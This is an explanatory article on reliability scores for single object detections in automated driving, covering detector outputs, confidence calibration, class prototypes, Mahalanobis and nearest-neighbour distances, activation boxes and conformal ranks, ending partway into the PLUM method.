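# Reliability scores for single object detections, and how class prototypes are used to check them

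## What an object detector reports, and what makes one detection reliable

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that locates objects in a camera image or laser scan and assigns each a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". It outputs a list of boxes. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes each box as a rectangle (in three dimensions, a cuboid) fitted tightly around an object, with a predicted class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detection is one box with its class and score.

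Automated vehicles plan their path from lists of detected objects, so a wrong or missing entry can cause harm. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber vehicle did not correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, and killed the pedestrian.

Detectors often give a wrong detection a high confidence score, so the score is an imperfect warning of error. In an example from Lee, Park and Kang (2026), *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, a detector whose classes include horses but not giraffes labels a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. Researchers have therefore looked for other reliability scores, which are numbers that indicate how far one can rely on a single detection. One family of these scores uses the detection's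 feature, the vector of internal network activations that describes the region inside the box. A prototype check compares this feature with class prototypes, which are stored references such as the mean feature of the training detections labelled "horse". The check that Lee and colleagues propose gives the giraffe 0.002 and a real horse 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. They picked the two animals to illustrate the method, so these two results are weak evidence of how often it works.

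### From an image to a list of boxes

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is a convenient example because its stages are easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues still use it as their main detector.

The image passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that turns it into a coarse grid of vectors. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gives about 60 by 40 grid positions. A small network slides over the grid and uses nine template boxes, called anchors, at every position. The anchors come in three sizes and three shapes, and there are roughly 20,000 of them for the whole image. For each anchor, the network computes a score for "object or no object" and four corrections to the anchor's position and size. Many of the resulting boxes overlap, so the program removes near-duplicates. About 2,000 boxes remain, and the program passes on the best few hundred as proposals. It clips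 any proposal that extends past the edge of the image.

*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) introduced the second half of the detector. For each proposal, a pooling layer divides the part of the feature map inside the box into a small grid, for example 7 by 7 cells, and keeps the largest activation in each cell. A lorry that fills the image and a pedestrian 40 pixels tall therefore yield descriptions of the same length. Further layers turn this description into two outputs. The first is a set of class scores for the K known classes and a catch-all "background" class. The second is a set of four offsets per class, which move and resize the proposal to fit the object better.

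Several proposals usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Girshick runs this step separately for each class, so the detector can report one animal twice, once as "horse" and once as "cow".

Finally, the program discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, which engineers choose by experiment. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), they usually choose the threshold that maximises mean average precision, a summary of detection accuracy over all classes, on test images of known objects. Lee and colleagues optimise a different accuracy measure and arrive at 0.57 for a detector of everyday objects and 0.40 for a detector of road users, although both have the same architecture. Only the second detector would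 pass a box with a confidence of 0.45 to the planner.

Other detectors, such as the YOLO family, compute boxes and class scores directly from the feature grid, without proposals. Every design computes features that a prototype check can use, though the choice of layer matters a good deal.

### Right, wrong and missing detections

To judge a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in a set of test images, and these annotations serve as ground truth. The usual measure of agreement between a predicted box A and an annotated box B is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

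IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose the annotated box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the detector places a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of only a third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5, and a shift of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33.

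A detection is a true positive if it has the same class as an annotated object and overlaps it by at least a chosen IoU, often 0.5. Each annotated object can match only one detection, so a second box on the same car is a false positive, as is any other detection without a match. An annotated object without a matching detection is a missed object. One mistake can produce both kinds of error. *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Khandal and Vidyarthi, 2021) shows a pedestrian at the roadside whom a YOLO detector labels as a cyclist. The cyclist is a false positive, and the pedestrian is a missed object unless another box on the same spot has the right label. The detection's confidence is only 0.12, so almost any threshold would remove the false cyclist, but the pedestrian would still be missed.

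On the road there are no annotations to check detections against, so a reliability score has to stand in for them. The score can only assess boxes that the detector reports. *FindMeIfYouCan* notes that a detector can either mistake an object of an unknown class for a known class, with a confidence above the threshold, or ignore it. A prototype check on the final detections can catch the false label but not the ignored object, because that object has no box to check.

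### Where the confidence score comes from

In Girshick's detector the confidence score is the estimated probability of the class. The last layer computes one raw score z for each class and for "background", and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here k = 0 stands for "background". Not all detectors define the score this way. Khandal and Vidyarthi describe YOLO's score as covering both the class and the box, and some detectors multiply the class probability by an estimate of box quality. A score of 0.8 may therefore have different meanings for different detectors.

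Training shapes the number by labeling proposals and penalizing a low probability for the correct label. A proposal that overlaps an annotated object with an IoU of at least 0.5 gets that object's class u as its label, and one with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 gets "background". Training tries to lower a penalty called the loss, which is −log p_u for the class, plus a term for the box coordinates if the label is a real object. The class penalty is 0.69 at p_u = 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99.

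There is some reason to read the score as a probability, because this loss, averaged over unlimited fresh images, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. But a training set is finite, and the network trains on the same images many times. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training boxes correctly, the loss still falls as p_u on those boxes rises from 0.9 towards 0.99. The loss does not measure how often a score of 0.99 will be wrong on new images.

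Scores are less reliable for objects outside the K classes. The softmax has to distribute all the probability over the known classes and "background", so *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes the network as forced to choose a label, often a known class with high confidence. The detector can learn to treat some of these objects as background, because the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN learns to reject anchors that overlap no annotated object by 0.3 or more. These include anchors on unlabelled objects in the training images, such as a litter bin. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) calls such objects "known unknowns" and criticises earlier tests for mixing them with objects that never appeared in training. The loss contains no information about objects that never appeared, so training does not push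 their scores down.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers built from linear layers and ReLU units almost always give high confidence far from their training data. Many networks are of this type. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every raw score z is a linear function of the input. Moving away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually leads into a region that extends forever, where the gap between the highest raw score and the next generally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997.

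The theorem does not fully explain why the giraffe is mislabeled. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values are bounded, so a real image cannot lie arbitrarily far from the training data and its confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. The more direct cause is probably the giraffe's resemblance to known classes. In the examples of *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), Faster R-CNN labels a goat "cow", and several detectors label a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse". These known classes share legs, fur and a grassy background with the unknown animals. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) credits Dhamija and colleagues with the general finding that leading detectors often assign unknown objects to known classes with high confidence.

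### Five meanings of "reliable"

"Is this detection reliable?" can mean any of five questions: is the class right, is the box well placed, is the object of a kind the detector was trained to recognize, does the stated probability match how often such detections are correct, and would an error matter for driving? The answers can differ for the same box.

The confidence score is the detector's own number for the class it has chosen, so it mainly concerns the class rather than the box. Uncertainty is broader and covers whatever remains unknown about the class or the box, given the image and the training data. Part of it, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from blur, darkness or a lack of pixels in the image, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Another part, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in the training data, which more data could close. Yatbaz and colleagues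 treat confidence and uncertainty as two sides of one quantity, and add that the value a network produces may be unrealistic. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of recent YOLO detectors, likewise warns that their scores are not necessarily a calibrated measure of either kind of uncertainty.

The class score is a poor measure of box placement because a proposal with an IoU of 0.55 and one with 0.95 receive the same class label in training. In *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of only 0.217 between class confidence and true IoU among boxes with an IoU above 0.5. Because duplicate removal keeps the box with the highest class confidence, it discarded more than half of the boxes with an IoU above 0.9. They added a network branch that learns to predict the IoU from shifted copies of annotated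 boxes, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.617 with the true IoU. *CIA-SSD* (2020), a detector for laser scans, corrects its class score with such a prediction. *IoU-aware Single-stage Object Detector for Accurate Localization* (2019) does much the same for camera images but reports that a large gap between predicted and true IoU remains, so even a predicted IoU is only a rough guide to placement.

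Novelty is the degree to which an input differs from the training data. Researchers divide inputs into in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD), but they define the boundary differently. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) counts both classes and scenarios that were absent from training as OOD, so a car of a known class could qualify if the training data had no snow and the car is in snow. Lee and colleagues consider only the object's class, so under their definition the car is still a known object. If a score flags the car because of the snow, that is a false alarm only under the narrower definition.

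A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its detections are correct. For example, nine in ten of all detections with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of detections and cannot be verified on a single one. It also doesn't guarantee that the scores help find errors. If 80% of a detector's detections are correct, assigning 0.8 to every box gives perfect calibration overall, but correct and incorrect detections then have the same score.

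A detector's confidence scores can stop matching its accuracy when image conditions change. When Khandal and Vidyarthi added noise and blur to road images, their detector's average confidence fell from 0.953 to 0.858, while their measure of misclassification rose from 0.141 to about 0.27. The direction of these changes is plausible, but the study is small. Its error measure also counts missed objects, which have no confidence score, so these figures do not directly measure calibration.

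Finally, criticality is how much the object, and therefore an error about it, could affect the safety of the vehicle's next manoeuvres. It depends on factors such as the object's distance, whether it shares the vehicle's path, and the time to a possible collision. Both correct and wrong detections can be critical or uncritical.

### Four hard cases

A prototype check takes the feature pooled inside the box and compares it with features of known classes. Four situations on the road show the limits of this comparison.

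When the image border cuts a pedestrian in half, the class "pedestrian" is still right and the object is still of a known kind. But the feature describes half a body, so it lies further from a prototype shaped mostly by whole bodies. In a test on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, Lee and colleagues ranked each detection against a common pool of known detections and set an alarm level that should flag 5% of known objects. It flagged 16.8% of those at the image border and 4.6% of the others. The false alarms largely disappear if the check compares border boxes only with other border boxes of similar size, but a cut-off object still provides less evidence. In a test on everyday photographs, among boxes of one size group, a known object scored higher than an unknown one in 94.2% of pairs when the boxes lay inside the image and in 88.6% when they touched the border. A comparison with class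 features can therefore help judge whether the cut-off object is of a known kind, and also check its class if it reports the nearest prototype, but with less certainty than for a whole figure. The comparison does not show whether the pedestrian is about to step in front of the car.

A person printed on a bus advertisement is a harder case because one must first decide what the right answer is. Lee and colleagues call a detection in-distribution when its box covers an object of a known class. Here the box covers ink on a panel, so for a planner that has to predict where people will walk, the detection is a false positive. Yet "unknown object" does not fit well either, since the panel is part of a bus and buses are usually a known class. A prototype check would probably pass the detection, because the prototype for "person" is an average over camera images of people, and a good photograph on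 a bus reproduces most of what those images contain. The feature also takes in a little of the surroundings of the box, and the figure may be too large or lack legs, but no experiment by Lee and colleagues tests whether these cues are enough to reject the detection. The check measures resemblance to known people, so establishing whether a person is actually there requires other evidence. Yatbaz and colleagues describe monitors that look for contradictions between sensors or algorithms, and a laser scanner that measures a flat surface where the camera detector reports a body would supply one.

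A detection can also have the correct class but a badly placed box. Khandal and Vidyarthi give an example in which the box around the nearest car is far too large and the detector misses the motorcycle directly behind it. A prototype check can confirm that the box contains a car but may reveal almost nothing about whether its edges are in the right place. Lee and colleagues deliberately average the feature over the box to remove the effect of the object's position inside it. When they randomly shifted and stretched the boxes so that the new ones overlapped the old ones with a mean IoU of 0.64, the share of correctly ordered pairs of known and unknown objects fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Some older scores computed from a later layer of the network lost 8 to 16 points under the same treatment. Their features respond to both placement and class, so a low score would not show which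 of the two is wrong. A trained IoU estimate is better for checking the box itself.

The last case is a distant car that no manoeuvre depends on. Such cars appear in small boxes, which make up most of driving data. In the BDD100K test, 87% of the detections on images of known objects were less than about 112 pixels across and lay away from the border. With unknown objects from the photo collection MS-COCO, the prototype check of Lee and colleagues ordered 95.9% of pairs correctly for these small boxes and between 93.8% and 96.8% for larger ones. The comparison can therefore check class and novelty even for distant cars, although there is little need to know them here. It cannot assess criticality, because two cars 80 metres away can produce nearly the same feature even if one is parked behind a barrier and the other has broken down in the vehicle's own lane. Distinguishing them requires their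 positions, their speeds and the vehicle's planned path, none of which a class prototype contains.

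## Class prototypes, and how a distance becomes a score

A class prototype is a stored reference for one class in feature space, where each detection's feature is a point with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Detections of the same class tend to have similar features, so the pedestrians in the training data form a cloud of points. The pedestrian prototype describes where this cloud lies and sometimes its shape. To build prototypes, engineers run the trained detector over images of known objects and record the feature and class of each detection.

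### One mean per class, and three ways to measure distance

The simplest prototype is the mean μ of all training features of the class. A prototype check then needs a measure of how far a new feature z lies from μ. Three are common:

Cosine similarity: cos(z, μ) = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

Euclidean distance: ‖z − μ‖ = √((z₁ − μ₁)² + … + (z_d − μ_d)²)

Squared Mahalanobis distance: D²(z, μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ)

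Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the directions of the two vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. The Mahalanobis distance D uses the covariance matrix V, which describes how widely features spread around their class mean in each direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by the variance of its coordinate.

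Suppose features have only two coordinates and the pedestrian mean is (10, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. Detection A lies at (13, 0) and detection B at (10, 1.5). Their Euclidean distances from the mean are 3 and 1.5, so B is closer. Their squared Mahalanobis distances (D²) are 3²/4 = 2.25 and 1.5²/0.25 = 9, so A is closer by this measure. This is because pedestrians vary much more in the first coordinate, so A is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean while B is 3. A also has the higher cosine similarity, 1 against 0.989, but only because it lies on the line from the origin through the mean. A detection at (20, 0) would also have a cosine similarity of 1, although its D² is 25.

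*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) brought the Mahalanobis distance into wide use for neural networks. The method estimates a single covariance matrix for all classes by averaging (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over all training features, where z is a feature and μ is the mean of its class. The score is −D², where D is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

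This amounts to assuming that every class forms a Gaussian cloud, an ellipsoid that is densest in the middle, and that all the ellipsoids have the same size and orientation. Lee and colleagues (2018) point out that such features would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Clouds of other shapes can give the same probabilities, however, and the paper concludes only that the features might be Gaussian. In its experiments, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied a statistical test of normality to the features of each class, and every class failed. With thousands of examples, such a test also detects small deviations from normality, so the failures alone do not show how much harm the assumption does.

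A practical reason to share the covariance is that, with 2,048 coordinates, V has about 2.1 million different entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand pedestrians. But the shared V is an average over classes, so in any direction where pedestrians vary more than cars, the check will be too strict with pedestrians and too lenient with cars.

Even a shared V can be hard to invert reliably, because some directions have almost no variance in the training data and dividing by a tiny variance inflates any deviation. Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore mix V with a multiple of the identity matrix, which pulls all variances towards their average. In the two-coordinate example, a mixture with 10% of the average variance would change the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of B would fall from 9 to 5.1, and that of A would rise from 2.25 to 2.4.

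The length of feature vectors can also distort distances. Known objects tend to produce longer vectors than unknown ones, so two known features can be far apart just because both are long. Sun and colleagues therefore scale every feature to length 1 before measuring distances. In one of their tests, this lowered the share of unknown images that passed the check by 61 percentage points. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports a similar problem with the Mahalanobis distance, which missed unknown images with short feature vectors until the features were scaled to unit length. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this step adds nothing to tune. However, scaling removes length information, so an object that differs from the known classes mainly in feature length becomes harder to recognise as unknown. For unit vectors,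 the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank detections in the same order.

### Centroids, stored examples, activation boxes and learned vectors

A single mean represents a class poorly if the class has several distinct appearances. The features of cars seen from behind and cars seen from the side may form two clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them. One remedy is to store several prototypes per class. A clustering algorithm such as k-means divides the class's training features into groups, and the mean of each group becomes a prototype. This assumes that the features form compact clusters, and someone has to choose the number of clusters.

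Another remedy is to keep the training features themselves. Sun and colleagues store them in a bank, measure the Euclidean distance from a new feature to every stored one, and use the distance to the k-th nearest as the score. A class can then have any shape, as long as the bank covers it densely enough. Their bank mixes all classes, so the score shows whether an object looks familiar but not which class it belongs to. Checking the class as well would require searching only that class's examples.

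They compared the bank with the Mahalanobis distance on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. Averaged over five sets of unknown images, FPR95 was 29% for the bank and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the results varied widely between sets. The Mahalanobis distance did much better than the bank on photographs of house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%).

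The stored examples can also be a small selection of the training images. In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) train a classifier that compares each image with such a selection. During training, they replace and prune examples that contribute little. They use the sum of an image's similarities to the remaining examples to measure how familiar the image is. Because each prototype is an actual photograph, a person can look at what the network matched.

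Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store ranges instead of points. For each coordinate, they record the lowest and highest values that the training examples of a class produced. They call the resulting box, whose sides are parallel to the axes, a box abstraction. It is a region of feature space, not the rectangle around an object in the image, so "activation box" is a clearer name here. In their example, five training inputs of one class give values between 0 and 0.04 in the first coordinate and between 0.27 and 0.39 in the second. The monitor accepts a new input at (0.03, 0.35), which lies inside the box, and rejects one at (0.03, 0.45), which lies outside it.

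An activation box treats each coordinate separately, so it includes combinations of values that never occurred in training. The corner (0.04, 0.39) is inside the box, although no training input had both values. A feature inside the box may therefore still belong to something other than the class, but a feature outside it has at least one value that the training examples of the class never produced. To reduce the empty space, Henzinger and colleagues cluster each class and give each cluster its own box. They also tried "octagons", which add limits on pairs of coordinates. Octagons took 121 seconds on handwritten digits, compared with 2 seconds for boxes, and plain boxes on four layers gave fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

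A new training example can only enlarge a box, so a class with few examples gets a box that is too small and leaves out ordinary members. Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge all boxes by 10% for a set of traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 images per class. A single odd training example can instead make a box too large by stretching a range far beyond what is typical.

The original method only accepts or rejects. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a graded score. The team counts how many of a feature's coordinates fall outside their range, or adds up how far outside they fall, and uses the result from the class's best-fitting box. A feature just outside in 3 of 2,048 coordinates then scores very differently from one outside in 900.

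Finally, prototypes can be vectors that are adjusted while the network trains. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moves each prototype slightly towards the features assigned to it after every batch of images, while the loss pulls features towards the prototypes of their own class. Because training shapes each class's features to fit its prototypes, the method does not have to find a shape that fits the class. It cannot be used with a frozen detector, whose weights must not change, because it requires training the network.

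### What the references cost, and how they compare

The memory requirements in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, assuming 10 classes, 100,000 training detections, and features of 2,048 numbers at 4 bytes each.

| Stored reference | Memory | Operations per new detection |
|---|---|---|
| One mean per class | 0.08 MB | 20,000 |
| One mean per class and a shared covariance | 17 MB | 4.2 million |
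| Ten centroids per class | 0.8 MB | 200,000 |
| Ten activation boxes per class, predicted class only | 1.6 MB | 40,000 |
| All 100,000 features | 820 MB | 205 million |
| A random 1% of the features | 8 MB | 2 million |

Learned vectors take as much computation as centroids at run time, but most of their computation goes into training. Both banks of stored features grow with the training data, while the other references in the table stay the same size. Sun and colleagues tested a random 1% of their bank on ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that it worked about as well as the full bank. The FPR95 was 54.3% with 1% and 54.7% with the full bank. With an efficient search library, the full bank increased the time per image from 7.0 to 10.3 milliseconds, and the 1% bank had no measurable effect.

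How well each reference works depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared several scores on two networks trained on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the AUROC, the probability (in percent) that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Chance is 50%. "Near" unknown images resemble the known classes more than "far" ones do.

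| Score | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 85.2 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 73.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest mean | 74.3 | 55.4 | 92.6 | 79.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 71.1 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| Activation boxes, predicted class | 91.8 | 75.5 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Activation boxes, weighted over classes | 95.1 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

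The Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance on near images with one network and beats the nearest-neighbour method with the other. For near images on ResNet-50, the plain softmax probability also beats every unweighted prototype score. The activation boxes do well throughout, but these results come from their inventors, and on ResNet-50 the boxes use an additional layer. All the tests use whole photographs with one label each. A detector also has to handle bounding boxes of different sizes, cut-off objects and crowded backgrounds, so the ranking may not carry over.

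### The predicted class or the nearest class

Methods differ in which prototypes they compare a detection with. Henzinger and colleagues use only the class the network predicted, while both groups led by researchers named Lee use the nearest class, regardless of the prediction.

The difference matters when the detector gives a known object the wrong label. Suppose the cyclist mean lies at (14, 2), the variances are the same as before, and the detector labels detection A "cyclist". The squared Mahalanobis distance from A to the cyclist mean is 1²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.25, so comparing A with its predicted class flags the detection. The squared distance to the nearest mean, the pedestrian mean, is still 2.25, so comparing A with the nearest class does not flag it. Reporting that the nearest class is "pedestrian" would expose the wrong label, but the distance alone does not include that information.

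When a detection is compared with its predicted class, a large distance from the class mean does not show what went wrong. The object may be a mislabelled pedestrian or belong to no known class, and a planner might want to treat these two cases quite differently. Comparing the detection with the nearest class separates them better, but this test becomes more lenient as classes are added, because an unknown object may happen to lie close to one of the new means. Neither comparison catches an unknown object that resembles the predicted class, such as a zebra labelled "horse".

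As a compromise, Yahiaoui and colleagues also computed the anomaly score for every class and averaged the results, weighted by the network's class probabilities. If a detection falls outside its range in 10 coordinates for "pedestrian" and in 40 for "cyclist", and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the combined score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22. This changed almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where the network usually gives one class nearly all the probability. On ImageNet it added about 3 points of AUROC with ResNet-50 but less than 2 with ViT-B/16 (last two rows of the table). Part of the gain may come from the softmax itself, since a less confident network gives more probability to classes that fit badly, which raises the score. The combined score therefore depends more on the detector's confidence than a pure distance does.

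### Judging the prototypes themselves

A distance is only as informative as the prototype it refers to. Two properties of a good prototype are cohesion, meaning that the features of its own class lie close to it, and separation, meaning that the prototypes of other classes lie far away. Peng and colleagues measure both with cosines:

cohesion(p) = average of cos(p, z) over the training features z assigned to p

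separation(p) = 1 − the highest cos(p, q) over all prototypes q of other classes

Low cohesion means ordinary members of the class are scattered, so a large distance is weak evidence of a problem. Low separation means the check can hardly distinguish two classes. When Peng and colleagues reproduced an earlier method with six learned prototypes for each of 100 classes, they found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes with a separation below 0.01. These collisions occurred between similar animals, such as leopards and tigers. A leopard labelled "tiger" would match one of these tiger prototypes about as well as a real tiger does.

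They attribute the collisions to giving every class the same number of prototypes. Their alternative fits between one and several clusters to each class and chooses the number k that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

N(k) · ln n − 2 ln L(k)

where n is the number of training images in the class, L(k) measures how well k clusters fit them, and N(k) counts the parameters that k clusters need. Another cluster has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters. Yahiaoui and colleagues use a simpler rule, the square root of the number of training images, which gives up to 70 clusters for a class of 5,000. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10 but slightly hurt the recognition of near unknowns on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images and the ranges of small clusters depend on a few extreme values.

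The score can also depend on prototype quality. Peng and colleagues add each prototype's cohesion and separation to get its quality, combine the qualities of all prototypes of a class into a class confidence, and divide the squared Mahalanobis distance by 1 + α × confidence, where α is a number they choose. If α × confidence is 0.5, a squared distance of 9 becomes 6. They reason that a well-formed class deserves more trust, but the division also shrinks the distance from unknown objects to that class. If all K prototypes of a class have the same quality Q, the class confidence is Q + τ ln K, where τ is a fixed positive setting, so the confidence rises with each additional prototype.

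Cohesion and separation describe the training data. Pedestrians photographed only in sunshine may form a very cohesive class, but its prototype can still fit pedestrians in fog poorly.

### From a distance to a score

The simplest way to use a distance is to compare it with a fixed threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of known images pass, which requires no unknown images. If the pedestrian features in the example were exactly Gaussian, the corresponding threshold for D² would be 5.99, so A would pass and B would not. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how far a detection is from the threshold, since squared distances of 6 and 600 trigger the same alarm.

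Many applications expect a score between 0 and 1, and many functions can convert a distance to that range. One of them, exp(−D²/2), gives 0.32 for A and 0.011 for B. With real features, its scores are far too small, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance of training features from their class means equals the number of coordinates. With 2,048 coordinates, a typical pedestrian would get exp(−1024), which is effectively zero. The distance has to be divided by a typical distance first, and the choice of divisor determines whether an ordinary detection gets 0.3 or 0.8, so the scores have no fixed meaning. Any rescaling that always gives smaller distances higher scores still preserves the order of the detections and therefore the AUROC.

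A conformal rank gives them one by comparing the new detection with known detections that played no part in building the prototypes. Let S be the score of the new detection, for example −D², and let r₁, …, r_n be the scores of n held-out reference detections of known objects. The rank is

u = (1 + number of references with r ≤ S) / (n + 1)

With 99 references, two of them at least as far out as B, B's rank is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. Unlike the Gaussian formula, which gave 0.011, the rank makes no assumption about the shape of the class.

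Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain why the rank limits false alarms. If the new detection is a known object like the references and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The value of u is then equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, so an alarm at u ≤ 0.05 has a 5% probability. In general, the probability that u ≤ α for such a detection is at most α, and ties only make alarms rarer. The 1 in the numerator counts the new detection itself, so u can never fall below 1/(n + 1), and an alarm level of 1% needs at least 99 references.

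The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores, from the n references and the new detection, is equally likely. Independent detections from the same source satisfy this. Using the references to compute the class means breaks exchangeability, because the means then lie slightly closer to the references than to new detections. References recorded in summer are also not exchangeable with detections in snow. Lee and colleagues (2026) add that detections in the same image depend on one another, and that a detector may behave differently on its training images than on new ones.

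Even when the condition holds, the limit applies to all known detections taken together. With a common pool, the check can flag too many objects of one kind and too few of another, as happened with objects at the image border in the BDD100K test. The limit also does not cover how many unknown objects the check finds. A rank of 0.03 does not mean that B has a 3% chance of being a pedestrian.

The limit also holds only on average over all possible reference sets. Bates and colleagues warn that a team has only one set, and its false-alarm rate may exceed the limit. With 99 independent references and an alarm level of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 9,999 references, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points. They also construct an adjusted rank that keeps the limit for the particular set in use, with a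 probability chosen in advance, but it may detect fewer unknown objects.

Ranks computed from the same reference set are slightly correlated, which matters if a monitor pools them to judge a whole scene. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool them, adds up their logarithms and assumes that the ranks are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples with three times as many new detections as references, a pooled test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

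## Scoring the boxes of a detector left unchanged

Retraining a detector takes time and can change how well it finds objects, so many methods keep the detector frozen and compute a reliability score from activations it already produces. Lee and colleagues call their version PLUM, short for "Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis score". It combines class means, a shared covariance, unit-length features and a conformal rank, and adds two choices that matter a great deal. It ranks each box only among boxes of similar size and border contact, and it takes the feature from an earlier layer than most older scores do. The paper is a 2026 preprint with public code, but there appears to be no independent replication yet.

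### From a box to a rank

The main test uses Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, whose stages are named res2 to res5. A feature pyramid, a set of layers after the backbone, combines the stages' outputs into maps of several resolutions so that the detector can find both small and large objects. The box head comes next and has two fully connected layers, fc1 and fc2, followed by the raw class scores, or logits.

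PLUM starts from the output of res5, a grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each. It pools the part of the grid inside the proposal box into 7 by 7 cells, averages the 49 cells and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Pixels outside the box still have some influence on this vector, because each grid position depends on a wide area of the image.

To build the prototypes, Lee and colleagues ran the detector on its training images and kept every detection above the usual confidence threshold. They used all 16,551 training images of PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and 10,000 random training images of BDD100K. Each detection counts towards its predicted class, even if the prediction is wrong. The method therefore requires no annotations, but a van that the detector labels "bus" shifts the bus mean slightly towards vans.

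Half of the images supply the class means and the shared covariance. A formula by Ledoit and Wolf sets how strongly PLUM pulls the variances towards their average, so nobody has to tune it:

V = (1 − ρ) V₀ + ρ m I, with ρ = min(β², δ²) / δ²

V₀ is the covariance of the training features around their class means, m is its average variance, and I is the identity matrix. The quantity δ² measures how far V₀ is from m I, and β² estimates how much of this gap is random error from the limited number of detections. ρ is the fraction of the gap attributed to random error. The raw score s of a new detection is the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

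The other half of the images serves to turn the raw score into a rank. PLUM first assigns every box a size level k from its width w and height h, in pixels of the network's input:

k = min(5, max(2, ⌊4 + log₂(√(wh) / 224)⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Boxes with √(wh) below 112 pixels get level 2, those from 112 to 224 get level 3, those from 224 to 448 get level 4, and larger ones get level 5. Each level is split into boxes that touch the image border and boxes that do not, which makes eight groups.

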